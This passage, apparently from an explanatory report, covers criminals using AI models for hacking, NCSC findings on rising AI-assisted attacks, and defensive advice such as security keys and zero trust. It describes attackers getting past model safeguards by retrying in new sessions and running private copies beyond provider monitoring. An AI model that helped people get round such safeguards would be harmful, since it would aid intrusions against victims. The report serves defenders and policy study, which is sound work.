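Some attackers already use open models. Three officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the attackers were combining software designed for red teams with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference that the safeguards on older open models were easy to overcome, and that attackers could always start a new session and try again. The Cursor hackers also retried in new sessions, but no provider could notice attackers doing this on a private copy of a model.

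The checks can still delay attackers. AISI argues that the gap gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to prepare before criminals can use similar abilities without safeguards. The trade in illegal access also suggests that some criminals still prefer closed models. But the delay may be too short for some repairs. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each.

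It is less clear that open models cost attackers more. At advertised prices, a full run of AISI's network test cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Attackers who want to avoid every provider also need powerful computers and the skill to set up their own agent, whereas Cursor comes with one. They could instead rent an open model from a hosting company, but that company might keep customer records.

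Records are another reason to keep attackers on closed models, or at least to make them take risks to use those models. A provider's account details, payments and stored requests can help investigators identify a hacker or warn victims. Attacks also leave evidence on the victim's network, whichever model the hacker uses. The NCSC says current AI attack tools are noisy, which makes them easier to detect, but warns that this may change "if future frameworks prioritise stealth" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

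### Official advice to defenders

The NCSC says AI hasn't made established security measures obsolete. Its officials found that none of the weaknesses in the recent attacks were new, and that good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" the agency had seen. They also wrote that the AI tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but gave attackers no new capability.

Such practice could have obstructed the Aurora hackers at several points. If a VPN requires a physical security key as well as a password, a stolen password isn't enough to get in. Removing passwords from shared files would have given the agents less to find. The NCSC also recommends zero trust, in which a company's systems keep checking users and devices after they have entered the network. An intruder with an employee's login then can't reach other machines through the VPN connection alone.

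The agency's estimate may not apply fully to Aurora. The agency described attacks in which AI tools rapidly searched for weaknesses in systems exposed to the internet, whereas the Cursor hackers often started with stolen logins. Companies also may not prevent every attack they could, because many of these measures are years old and still haven't been applied everywhere.

David Chismon, one of the three NCSC officials, has warned that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on. The agency is concerned that companies have less time to correct old mistakes. An attacker's AI tools can now take minutes to find a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.
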